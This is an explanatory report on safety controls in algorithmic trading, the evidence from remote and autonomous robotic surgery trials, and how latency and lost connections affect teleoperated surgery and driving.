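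The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, the firm lost $2.7 million in an incident in which the monitoring tool had not ranked alerts by size, so staff dealt with them one after another. The regulator also found that Citigroup had tested its systems separately. Sending an absurdly large basket through the whole chain in a test environment might have revealed that London had no hard block on a basket's total value.

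### What the rules require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) contains the EU's main rules for firms that trade with algorithms. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of markets it uses. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. The firm must also test every year whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

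The firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. The firm also needs to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order. Without that information, staff who want to stop one faulty program might have to cancel every order. At all times, compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does.

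Firms also have to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in that time. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for responding to an alert and requires only that firms act as soon as possible. Citigroup's first 284 alerts all appeared within six seconds, but nobody on the covering desk acted on them before the trader cancelled.

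A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned unwanted shares. Stopping can also create a new risk when a firm has completed only half of a set of trades meant to offset each other. Trading therefore has no safe state as simple as a parked car, and staff need a plan for the positions that remain after a stop.

The SEC adopted the US market access rule in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. A capital limit that automatically blocks further orders has a similar effect to a kill switch, which the rule doesn't mention, and it doesn't depend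 on anyone noticing the problem.

Knight had been subject to this rule for a year before its collapse and had concluded that it complied. In its assessment, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, far less than it had lost in trading.

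ESMA's non-binding briefing of 26 February 2026 adds detail to the EU rules. It followed a review of firms' pre-trade controls that European supervisors carried out after the sudden market fall of May 2022. ESMA says that a limit is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. It also says that traders must not get round a hard block by splitting an order, and that changes to the limits should involve the risk and compliance departments.

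ESMA also wants firms to check both parent and child orders, and to compare the running total of the child orders with the size of the parent. At Knight, each child order could look normal, but a running total would have shown that the router had already bought or sold everything the customer wanted.

ESMA expects both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time. It doesn't regard the head of a trading desk as independent of that desk's traders, and it thinks an IT department lacks the power to challenge a trader. At Citigroup, the team that usually monitored internal orders belonged to the technology division, so it probably wouldn't have counted as the independent function.

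### What AI does in live trading

The official accounts of the three failures describe a badly chosen selling rule, forgotten code and a number in the wrong field, and none attributes the failure to a trained model. Since then, machine learning has become more common in trading, mostly for deciding what to buy or sell. ESMA reports that some market participants use reinforcement learning, deep learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, such as a forecast that a share will rise. Traditional trading software then turns the signals into orders, often without human intervention.

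ESMA gives no figures for the use of language models and describes no language-model agent that runs a trading account by itself. A language model often needs a second or more to answer, which is too slow for high-frequency trading. But it could read company reports and news for a strategy that holds shares for days.

This division of work makes supervision easier in one respect, because a limit on order size works whether the signal came from a neural network or a person. But a trained model can lose money through thousands of orders of normal size, so firms also need limits on total positions and losses. ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of AI-generated signals when they design their pre-trade controls.

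The briefing also warns that small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains a model every week and its average order grows by 2% each time. No single update looks important, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large. The firm would see the change if it compared each new version with the last fully tested one, rather than with the previous week's.

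The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. Trading firms must still meet existing rules, from which ESMA concludes that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA does not specify how detailed the explanation has to be, which matters a great deal for a large neural network.

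### When many models act alike

Limits at each firm can't prevent trouble that arises when many firms make the same trade at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from major economies, had listed AI-driven market correlations among its concerns in November 2024. Neither body reported a crash that AI had caused.

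An example with invented numbers shows why similarity between models matters. Suppose 50 firms each use a model that sells $100 million of shares in 2% of all trading minutes. If the models decide independently, ten or more of them will sell in the same minute about once in 200 years. If they all follow the same signal, all 50 will sell together about eight times a day, for a total of $5 billion each time, even though every firm is still within its own limits.

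Firms that use the same AI supplier or the same training data may still trade differently, because they have different clients, time horizons and limits. They also have a reason to differ, since a strategy usually becomes less profitable when many others copy it. Correlated selling can also happen without AI, as it did in the Flash Crash. The risk from AI depends on how many firms rely on similar models and how much money those models control, so supervisors would need to collect that information across firms.

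When many firms' trading models sell at once, kill switches at individual firms may not help and could make the crash worse, because each firm that withdraws leaves fewer potential buyers. An exchange can instead pause trading for everyone, as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did in 2010. But if the models all still signal a sale when trading resumes, the selling will start again unless people or differently designed programs are willing to buy.

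## How does a surgeon operate on a distant patient, and how safe has it been?

In telesurgery, a surgeon sits at a console in one hospital and controls a robot that operates on a patient in another. If the connection fails while the patient is bleeding, the surgeon can no longer help, so a remote operation needs people at the bedside who can take over. Published studies report very few failures, but they cover too few patients to measure the risk of a rare disaster.

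### From the surgeon's hands to the patient

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment for a Chinese trial published in the BMJ in January 2026. Before each operation, the distant surgeon held a remote consultation with the patient's hospital, and engineers tested the robot and the communication lines. The robot in the operating room had four arms, which held a camera and instruments inserted into the body through small cuts.

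The surgeon watches three-dimensional video from the camera and moves a pair of hand controls. The console turns these movements into data, a dedicated line carries the data to the other hospital, and the robot's arms reproduce the movements inside the patient. The same line carries the video back. A backup line can replace the main one, and a separate 5G connection lets the surgeon talk to the bedside team. If the remote system fails, a local surgeon can finish the operation with the same robot from a second console in the operating room.

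Remote surgery is teleoperation, and so is ordinary robotic surgery, where the console is a few metres from the patient. Surgeons use robots in almost a quarter of operations in the United States and control all the robots' movements, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025).

Some software between the surgeon's hand and the instrument can filter out tremor and scale movements down, so that the instrument moves one centimetre when the hand moves three. This is mostly conventional signal processing. The trial's monitoring software, which tracked delays and lost video frames to warn of trouble early, doesn't need AI either.

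Trained models mainly help with what the surgeon sees. They can mark anatomy on the image, estimate an instrument's position relative to a scan, or warn when the instrument is approaching a delicate structure. They can also steer the camera to keep the instruments in view. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* describes camera control as a natural starting point for autonomy, because it relieves surgeons of a routine task without replacing their judgement.

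### New York to Strasbourg, and a long gap

In 2001 the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux, working from New York, removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg with a robot called Zeus. The operation succeeded, but the telecommunications of the time made it prohibitively difficult to repeat, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Leads Groundbreaking Prostatectomy on Patient 7,000 Miles Away* (2025). Fong, Raptis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, add that legal problems and the design of the robots held telesurgery back.

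In 2005, Mehran Anvari's team in Canada reported 21 remote operations between Hamilton and North Bay, 400 km apart, without serious complications. Another series, published in 2003, covered 17 procedures between Baltimore and Rome. Fong and colleagues list two in which the team had to convert to another method because of problems that even a perfect network would not have prevented. One patient developed a severe heart rhythm disturbance, and the other had scar tissue that kept the surgeons from isolating the kidney.

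Since then, fast and reliable lines have become cheaper, and manufacturers have designed robots for remote use. Fong and colleagues count over 500 remote robotic operations on people worldwide, and China has approved a system for remote surgery. But until recently, the evidence came from individual cases and small groups of patients. The review *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* found no randomised multicentre trials.

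### The first randomised trial

Wang and colleagues recruited patients who needed their prostate removed because of cancer, or part of a kidney removed because of a tumour. They screened 381 people, excluded 309 and randomly assigned the remaining 72 to remote or local robotic surgery. The operations took place at five hospitals between December 2023 and April 2024. Surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in Urumqi, Harbin, Hangzhou and Hefei, 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and surgeons in those cities operated on patients in Beijing. Every surgeon had completed more than 500 robotic operations.

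An operation counted as a success if the team followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to large blood vessels or neighbouring organs, did not switch to another method, such as from remote to local control, and did not postpone the operation because equipment had failed.

| | Remote surgery | Local surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 36 | 36 |
| Withdrew | 4 | 5 |
| Had the operation | 32 | 31 |
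| Success among those operated on | 32 (100%) | 30 (96.8%) |
| Success among all randomised, partly estimated | 36 (100%) | 34 (94.4%) |
| Median operating time | 151.5 min | 135 min |
| Median blood loss | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 3% | 16% |
| Serious complications | 1 | 0 |

The only observed failure was in the local group. A piece of equipment crushed a cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia, and the hospital postponed the operation by three days. The second local failure is a statistical estimate for patients who had withdrawn. The only serious complication was a heart attack in the remote group, which the researchers considered not directly related to the surgery. No patient died or needed a transfusion.

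The trial tested whether remote surgery was non-inferior to local surgery, meaning not worse by more than a set margin, which Wang and colleagues chose as 10 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between surgeons, they estimated that the success rate was 2 points higher with remote surgery (95% credible interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher), which meets their criterion for non-inferiority.

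The margin is generous, because the researchers expected about 98% of operations to succeed, but remote surgery would still have counted as non-inferior with a true success rate just above 88%. They chose this margin after discussions between clinicians and engineers, partly because earlier studies of the widely used da Vinci robot had reported success rates from 79.2% to 96.5%. They justified it by arguing that most telesurgery failures would mean switching to the local console, which is much less serious than injuring the patient.

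Some secondary results should also be read with caution. Remote surgeons rated their workload at 29, compared with 48 for local surgeons, but they knew which kind of surgery they were doing. The surgical teams judged success themselves, though they kept videos that others could check. Some of the paper's authors work for Edge Medical, which makes the robot. The difference in cancer cells at the edge of the tissue is based on about six patients, and Wang and colleagues say it needs further research.

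### What 32 operations can't show

If remote surgery failed in 1 operation in 200, a series of 32 operations would still have an 85% chance of no failures. A run of 32 successes is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%. Researchers would need about 3,000 operations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The 500 or so operations worldwide don't settle this either. Even if a particular kind of accident happened in none of them, it could still happen in as many as 1 in 170 operations. Hospitals are also more likely to publish successes than failures. The surgeons were unusually experienced, and the patients were carefully selected. The trial, for example, excluded people who were severely ill with heart disease or had a body mass index above 30.

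The trial also provides no evidence on how well a takeover works during an emergency, because no remote operation switched to the local console. The researchers write that the switch can be rapid but don't report how long it takes. A drill in which engineers disconnect the line without warning during a simulated operation would provide more evidence than another 30 uneventful operations.

### Across continents

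*Clinical and Technical Outcomes of Transcontinental Urological Telesurgery* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 operations on patients in Kuwait between December 2024 and November 2025. The same surgeon performed eight from Shanghai, two from Strasbourg and one from Muscat. He removed prostates, kidneys and parts of kidneys, operating over a fibre-optic line with 5G as backup. A second experienced robotic surgeon stood by in the operating room in Kuwait with a plan for taking over.

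The team recorded no technical problems or complications, and no cancer had returned after 3 to 14 months. The series had no comparison group, and its results depend on one surgeon's skill, but it shows that operations are possible with considerably more delay than in the Chinese trial. The table compares the average latency with the theoretical minimum, which is the time light would take to travel through a straight glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond.

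| Route | Distance | Minimum round trip | Measured round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Hefei | 1,000 km | 10 ms | 20.1 ms |
| Beijing–Harbin | about 1,300 km | 13 ms | 22.8 ms |
| Beijing–Hangzhou | about 1,300 km | 13 ms | 30.6 ms |
| Muscat–Kuwait | 1,590 km | 16 ms | 46 ms |
| Beijing–Urumqi | 2,800 km | 28 ms | 47.5 ms |
| Strasbourg–Kuwait | 5,000 km | 50 ms | 103 ms |
| Shanghai–Kuwait | 7,000 km | 70 ms | 166.6 ms |

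The figures for the Chinese trial cover only network delay. The camera, video processing, screen and robot's arms add more. Fong and colleagues recommend a total latency below 300 ms, and ideally below 200 ms, based partly on laboratory studies of surgeons working with delay. If the Shanghai figure also covers only the network, the total may well have been above 200 ms.

Latency can be high even over a short distance. The review *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* describes an operation over 52 km with a 5G connection, where latency averaged 140 ms and peaked at 464 ms. The surgeon completed it without losing any video frames, but a peak matters more than the average if it comes while the surgeon is cutting near an artery. Studies don't always measure latency in the same way, so comparisons between them are rough.

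In June 2025, Vipul Patel operated from a hospital in Florida to remove the prostate of a 67-year-old man in Angola. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the operation as part of a clinical trial, the first trial of transcontinental telesurgery on people that it had allowed. A surgical team in Angola monitored the operation for problems, but none arose. The American College of Surgeons reported that Patel noticed no delay, but the signals travelled through 10,000 miles of cable, so the round trip must have taken at least 160 ms. A surgeon's impression is therefore not a reliable measure of delay.

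A distant surgeon can also advise a local team while that team operates, which is called telementoring. *Redefining Surgical Collaboration* describes a prostate operation in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where an experienced local team operated while a surgeon in Angola advised. If the connection had failed, the team would have lost its adviser but kept control of the instruments. Telementoring only works where the local surgeons can already do most of the operation.

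### How much could a robot do alone?

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, which researchers still use.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Reproduces the surgeon's movements | Commands every movement |
| 1: assistance | Guides or restricts movements | Keeps continuous control |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a task such as a row of stitches | Chooses the task, starts it and supervises |
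| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes and carries out a plan | Selects or approves the plan |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions during the operation | Supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Most commercial systems are at level 0. From level 2 up, surgeons move from teleoperation to supervisory control and face the same difficulty as the operators in Yokkaichi, who couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar valve movement was a clever choice or a mistake.

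In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out part of a gallbladder removal without help (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *SRT-H*, 2025). Two trained models control the robot. The upper model analyzes the scene and issues an instruction in words, such as to place the next clip or correct a misplaced instrument. The lower model turns the instruction into movements of the robot's arms. The upper model can therefore detect and correct the lower model's mistakes during the operation.

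The researchers tested the system on eight pig gallbladders that weren't in its training data. It completed the steps on all eight, and nobody intervened. Electronics360 reported that the system took longer than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that two research assistants without clinical jobs recorded the demonstrations used to train the robot, after a surgical resident had trained them. Press reports, by contrast, described a robot that had learned by watching surgeons. The assistants controlled the robot through more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs, about 20 hours in total. They deliberately started some movements from bad positions so that the models could learn to recover from errors.

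The robot performed 17 tasks in the operation. It grasped the gallbladder, put three clips on each of two tubes, cut both tubes, and returned its instrument to the starting position after each clip or cut. People had already exposed the tubes, which is delicate work. They had also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the bile duct. A surgeon's judgement is particularly valuable in those cases, because cutting the wrong tube can cause serious injury.

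Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. The organs were also outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The success rate doesn't include how often the system had to correct itself. Those corrections would matter a great deal in a living patient, because each one follows a wrong movement. The experiment is impressive as robotics, but it provides little evidence about whether a surgeon could safely leave the robot to work on its own.

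### Three out of four rabbits

A team in Seoul has since tested a trained model on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. They then had a two-armed robot perform the operation on four other rabbits.

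The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In each, it controlled the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds, from approaching the appendix to cutting it with an electrically heated tool. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped one arm during the handover, before the model moved it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week.

The surgeon watched from a console, could take back control at any moment, and had to press a key to tell the software which stage came next. The researchers had built a model to recognise the stage from the video, but its answer matched the surgeon's in only 24.6% of the robot's control steps. In simulations, the robot reached and gripped the tissue safely in 13 of 16 attempts when given the correct stage, but in only 4 of 16 when given a wrongly predicted one.

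The simulations also revealed a problem with how developers test such models, which is often by measuring how closely a model's movements match recorded human movements. When Yee and colleagues let more of the model's image-processing layers adapt to the surgical data, this score improved. But the proportion of attempts in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%, so the version with the best score was also the most dangerous.

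A surgeon supervising such an operation has little time to intervene. The robot applied electrical heat for three to five seconds per animal, so a surgeon who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and react could stop only part of a wrong cut. The researchers therefore also relied on automatic checks. For example, the tool could fire only if its jaws were closed and a person had released a safety lock.

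Patients may take longer to accept autonomous surgery than engineers take to develop it. In Britain, members of the public were willing to join telesurgery trials but said "not yet" to fully autonomous surgery, according to an editorial published with the Chinese trial and described in BMJ Group's *Telesurgery as reliable as standard robotic surgery for some urological procedures*.

### Reports of harm from AI in the operating room

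The most prominent injury reports concern the TruDi Navigation System, a much less ambitious use of AI. It shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The surgeon is in the room and holds the instruments. Acclarent, the manufacturer at the time, added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021, about three years after the device went on the market.

Before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). At least ten people were reported injured by November 2025, some with punctured skulls or with strokes after damage to major arteries (Modern Diplomacy, *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications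 and Mistakes*, 2026). Two stroke patients are suing in Texas and blame the AI.

Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. But the FDA collects them without establishing what caused the injury, and they don't show how many operations went well. If surgeons used the device nine times as often after 2021, the risk per operation may not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report incidents they would previously have ignored. However, many incidents never reach the FDA, so the true number could be higher.

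The reports are good grounds for an investigation. To show that the AI caused an injury, investigators would need the recorded display from the operation and a scan showing where the instrument really was. They could then run the old software on the same data and check whether it makes the same mistake. To tell whether the device had become more dangerous overall, they would also need the number of operations before and after the change.

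Recalls are a broader but cruder measure of safety. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* cites researchers who linked 60 AI-based medical devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of the device's authorisation. The count includes devices not used in surgery, and a manufacturer may recall a device before it has hurt anyone. The early recalls suggest that some faults are found only once hospitals start using a device.

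### Who must be in the room

In November 2025, the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association held a conference in California to agree on rules for remote surgery. Expert panels drafted 21 recommendations, participants voted on them, and a jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery approved them all. Fong and colleagues published the result in 2026.

They recommend a team that consists of the remote surgeon, a qualified practitioner at the patient's side, an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist, a circulating nurse, and a scrub nurse or technician. A local surgeon must also be able to perform the operation or control bleeding. How close this surgeon has to be depends on the risk:

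| Risk of the operation | Local surgeon | Instruments for open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| High | In the operating room during the critical parts | Immediately available, chosen for the case |
| Moderate or low | On site and available throughout | Available in the operating suite |

The panel classes an operation as high-risk if more than 1.5% of patients have major bleeding and need a transfusion. Removing part of the pancreas clearly qualifies, since over 10% of patients need a transfusion. In one large database that the paper cites, the transfusion rate for robotic gallbladder removal was 2.0%, so even this routine operation could count as high-risk.

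Before a hospital starts a remote surgery programme, both teams must rehearse emergencies in simulation. They practise removing the robot from the patient quickly, switching to open surgery because of bleeding, and coping with a failed robot or connection. They must also repeat standardised training periodically. On the day of an operation, they hold an extra briefing to check the equipment at both sites and agree who decides in each type of emergency. Nobody at Knight Capital or FirstEnergy had settled this in advance, and staff lost time.

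The recommended network should be available 99.999% of the time and switch automatically to a backup. That still allows about five minutes of interruption a year, which could all fall within one operation. Fong and colleagues advise surgeons to check the network before risky steps, such as cutting a major blood vessel, and consider whether to go ahead. None of the 21 recommendations sets a maximum time for the local surgeon to take over, although a hospital could easily time the takeover in rehearsals.

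The panel rated the evidence for its rule on local surgeons as low. Many of its members have a stake in the technology, including several who work for, or hold stock options in, companies that make surgical robots or remote surgery systems. But the panel recommended safeguards that make remote surgery more expensive and harder to introduce, so commercial interests are less likely to have shaped this part of its advice.

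These safeguards also limit where telesurgery can help. Supporters hope it will reach rural areas and war zones that have no specialist surgeons. Such places would still need a surgeon who can open the patient and stop the bleeding, as well as nurses, an anaesthetist and usually a supply of blood. A small hospital with a general surgeon could gain access to a distant cancer specialist, but one without any surgeon could not.

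## What do delay and lost connections do to control?

A few hundred milliseconds of delay can make a remotely steered car swerve, but it hardly matters to an operator deciding whether to close a valve. The effect depends on whether a distant person or a computer on site makes the continuous corrections. This also largely determines what happens when the connection fails.

### Where the milliseconds go

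Latency builds up at every stage between the camera and the actuators. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives example latencies for remote driving that exclude the driver's reaction time.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Camera and actuators together | about 50 ms |
| Encoding the video | 17–50 ms |
| Sending the video to the operator | 25–50 ms |
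| Decoding the video | 17–32 ms |
| Displaying it | about 44 ms |
| Sending the command back | 32 ms |
| Total round trip | about 185–260 ms |

Network delay accounts for only about a third of this total. But it can fluctuate by up to about 150 ms, and it increases by about 40 ms when a car switches from one mobile phone mast to the next.

The network's share can be even smaller in surgery. *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance* reports a test on a commercial line between two hospitals 150 km apart.

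The signals took 4 ms to travel there and back, while the video took 92 ms to get from the camera to the monitor, so a faster line could have reduced the delay by at most 4 ms.

Mechanical parts can add more delay than all the electronics. For *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), researchers drove a real car remotely over a 5G network. The wheels sometimes took 750 ms to follow a steering command, mainly because of the car's own control system and steering. The researchers considered the car safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h.

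Better equipment can shorten most of these delays, but light still takes at least 5 ms to travel 1,000 km through fibre. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes operations between Asia and the Middle East in which the signals travelled 28,000 km on each round trip. That distance takes at least 140 ms, and the measured average was 164 ms. Engineers could therefore remove at most 24 ms unless they found a shorter cable route.

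### Why a late correction overshoots

Suppose a remote driver sees that the car is half a metre too far to the left and steers right. The screen still shows the car as it was before the command arrived, so the driver sees no change and steers further. By the time the screen shows the car in the middle of the lane, the car has already drifted to the right. The driver then steers left and makes the same mistake in the other direction.

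A simple rule shows how much stability a delay costs:

lost phase = frequency of the swings × T

T is the round-trip latency. Phase is how far the correction lags behind the error, as a fraction of one full swing from left to right and back. A correction that lags by half a swing pushes the car the way it is already going, so the swings grow. The driver's reaction time and the steering already cause some lag. The phase margin is how much more lag can be added before the swings grow.

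Suppose the margin is a sixth of a swing (about 0.17) and each swing lasts two seconds. A 300 ms delay uses up 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 of a swing, nearly the whole margin. A 600 ms delay uses up 0.3, and the car becomes uncontrollable. The driver can get back to 0.15 only by making corrections half as fast, which usually means driving more slowly so that errors also build up more slowly. Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2024) combine latency and speed into a single "scaled delay" when they analyse whether a remotely driven car is stable.

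Delay affects surgeons in the same way. According to a review cited in *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*, a small delay does not change the time it takes to reach a target, but a longer delay makes the instrument start to swing back and forth around it.

Delay makes computers overshoot too. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested software that kept a simulated car in its lane using delayed images. The share of routes it completed fell below half at a one-way delay somewhere between 150 and 225 ms, and delaying the commands as well made it fail sooner. Replacing the remote driver with an AI in a distant data centre would therefore not solve the problem, because the AI has to run on a computer in the car to avoid the delay.

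The move-and-wait method from the early experiments with remote arms avoids overshooting because the operator never corrects an error that is still changing. But the operator must wait at least one signal round trip after every move, so someone on Earth doing a 20-move job on the Moon would spend at least 52 seconds waiting. Kamtam and colleagues report that operators still fall back on this method when latency reaches about a second. The method requires a scene that stays still between moves, so it suits moving a robot arm in a sealed chamber better than driving in traffic or operating on a bleeding patient.

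### How much delay is too much?

In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2022), 34 people used a surgical robot with round-trip delays of up to 300 ms, including video processing. Twenty were students or junior doctors with no experience as lead surgeons, and only five had done robotic surgery. The targets sat on a platform that moved from side to side 12 times a minute to imitate movement inside a living body.

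In the hardest task, participants moved six rings from one set of rods to another, passing each ring between two instruments.

| Round-trip delay | Time to move the rings |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | 40.7 s |
| 70 ms | 47.0 s |
| 100 ms | 51.2 s |
| 150 ms | 58.7 s |

Mistakes rose steeply only between 200 and 300 ms, perhaps because participants avoided them at shorter delays by working more slowly. Nankaku and colleagues conclude that delays of up to 100 ms may be acceptable, but participants were already slower at 70 ms, so this is partly a judgement about how much slowing a surgeon can tolerate. Participants also always faced the delays in order from short to long, so practice may have hidden some of the effect.

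Other teams had accepted delays of 200 to 500 ms in tests with still targets. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes one such test, in which 16 medical students practised on a simulator and rated the difficulty themselves. The study's conclusion was that a delay under 200 ms was ideal, 300 ms was suitable, and 800 ms or more made surgery quite difficult.

The target's movement explains much of the gap. If the platform moved 1 cm to each side, a target could travel about 1.3 mm in 100 ms and nearly 4 mm in 300 ms, so the operator was aiming at where the target had been. Delay doesn't cause this error with a still target, because its position on the screen remains correct.

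Some of the higher limits also rest on little evidence. After operating on six pigs and one patient, Marescaux's team suggested that a delay of 330 ms could be acceptable, but the average delay in those operations was 155 ms. In a letter to a medical journal, *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about telesurgery go beyond the evidence. They consider delays of 200–320 ms manageable only with well-optimised systems.

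In remote driving, performance tends to fall when the delay reaches around 300 ms. Lim, Hwang and colleagues tested 20 people with delays of up to 900 ms and found that performance declined only above 300 ms. Kamtam and colleagues conclude from many studies that delays under 170 ms have little effect, those over 300 ms make driving difficult, and those over 700 ms make it almost impossible.

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated robot with a joystick, with a one-way delay of up to 500 ms on their commands. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. The participants' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, in a way that suggests greater mental effort. A remote driver may therefore be working harder even when the delay is too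 short to noticeably affect the car's path.

Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay because they found no significant further change between 400 and 500 ms. This is a weak argument for a safety limit, because performance had already declined by 300 ms and a test with ten people can easily miss a further decline.

The thresholds also depend on what each study counts as delay. One team may report only the delay it added, while another includes delay from the camera and screen. Tasks and skills also differ between studies. A limit measured with a slow robot on an empty course can't be applied to a car at city speed, and a delay that a surgeon can tolerate while stitching may be too long for work beside a beating heart.

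### What the robotaxi companies reported

Senator Markey asked the seven driverless vehicle companies for their average and worst-case latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way figures:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | No figure |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | No figure |
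| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 ms |
| Tesla | No figure | No figure |
| Aurora | No figure | No figure |

According to Motional's answer, video takes much longer to reach the helper than a short command takes to reach the car, so doubling either one-way delay would give the wrong round-trip time.

Waymo argues that distance matters much less than the network, because its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the higher latency for helpers abroad undermines this claim. Both have a point, since a thousand miles of fibre adds only about 8 ms each way, but the roughly 11,000 km between California and the Philippines adds at least 55 ms. That is over half of the extra 100 ms for helpers abroad.

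These delays would be serious if the helpers were driving. Suppose a remote driver at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, sees a picture that is 250 ms old, needs one second to react, and sends a command that takes another 250 ms:

13.4 × (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) = 20 metres

The car travels this far before it starts to brake, and it needs about another 13 metres to stop under firm braking. A driver in the car with the same reaction time would start braking 6.7 metres earlier.

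Tesla's software limits remote drivers to 10 mph. At that speed, the car would travel 6.7 metres before braking, including 2.2 metres due to latency. Tesla also says in its letter to Markey that the car checks the connection quality before accepting commands. The speed limit makes long delays less dangerous, but the lack of a latency figure matters more for Tesla than for Aurora, because Aurora's helpers can't drive the trucks.

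### Why advice can arrive late

Delay matters less in remote assistance because the car keeps driving itself and the helper answers less urgent questions, such as which lane leads around a blocked street. If an answer arrives half a second late, the car usually waits half a second longer. Zoox claims in its letter that the car's own checks would also catch dangerous advice based on an outdated picture.

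How quickly advice becomes outdated depends on what it is about. Advice that a road is closed will probably still be correct in a minute, but advice that a junction is clear may be wrong in a second. May Mobility's system blocks commands that have expired. A car could also compare the scene the helper saw with the current one and request new advice if something important has changed.

These checks rely on the car recognising the change, and they may fail after a helper has told the car it can drive through an area it would have avoided. Shi and colleagues want the helper to keep watching in such cases, so the helper's delay matters again. Markey's office asked whether an outdated picture contributed to Waymo's school bus incident in Austin, but it had no evidence either way. It also found no research establishing what latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

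### When the connection fails

A machine has to detect that it has lost contact before it can respond. A common method is to send a short signal at regular intervals and treat the link as lost when too many signals are missing. A short waiting time causes needless stops during brief interruptions, but a long one leaves the machine without supervision. A remotely driven car at 30 mph covers 6.7 metres in half a second.

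Backup lines can prevent many interruptions. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* describes a system that switches between networks automatically, and no video frames were lost in any of the trial's operations. Kamtam and colleagues give preferred reliability targets of 99% for data sent to a remote driver and 99.999% for commands sent to the car. The stricter target for commands makes sense because a missing brake command may cause a crash, whereas a driver can usually cope with one missing video frame.

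In one of five operations described in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, a cable came loose inside the hospital and the remote surgeon's commands stopped reaching the robot, so the bedside surgeon took over. The network itself worked well in all five operations, with a latency of about 12 ms. None of the operations in the BMJ trial tested such a takeover.

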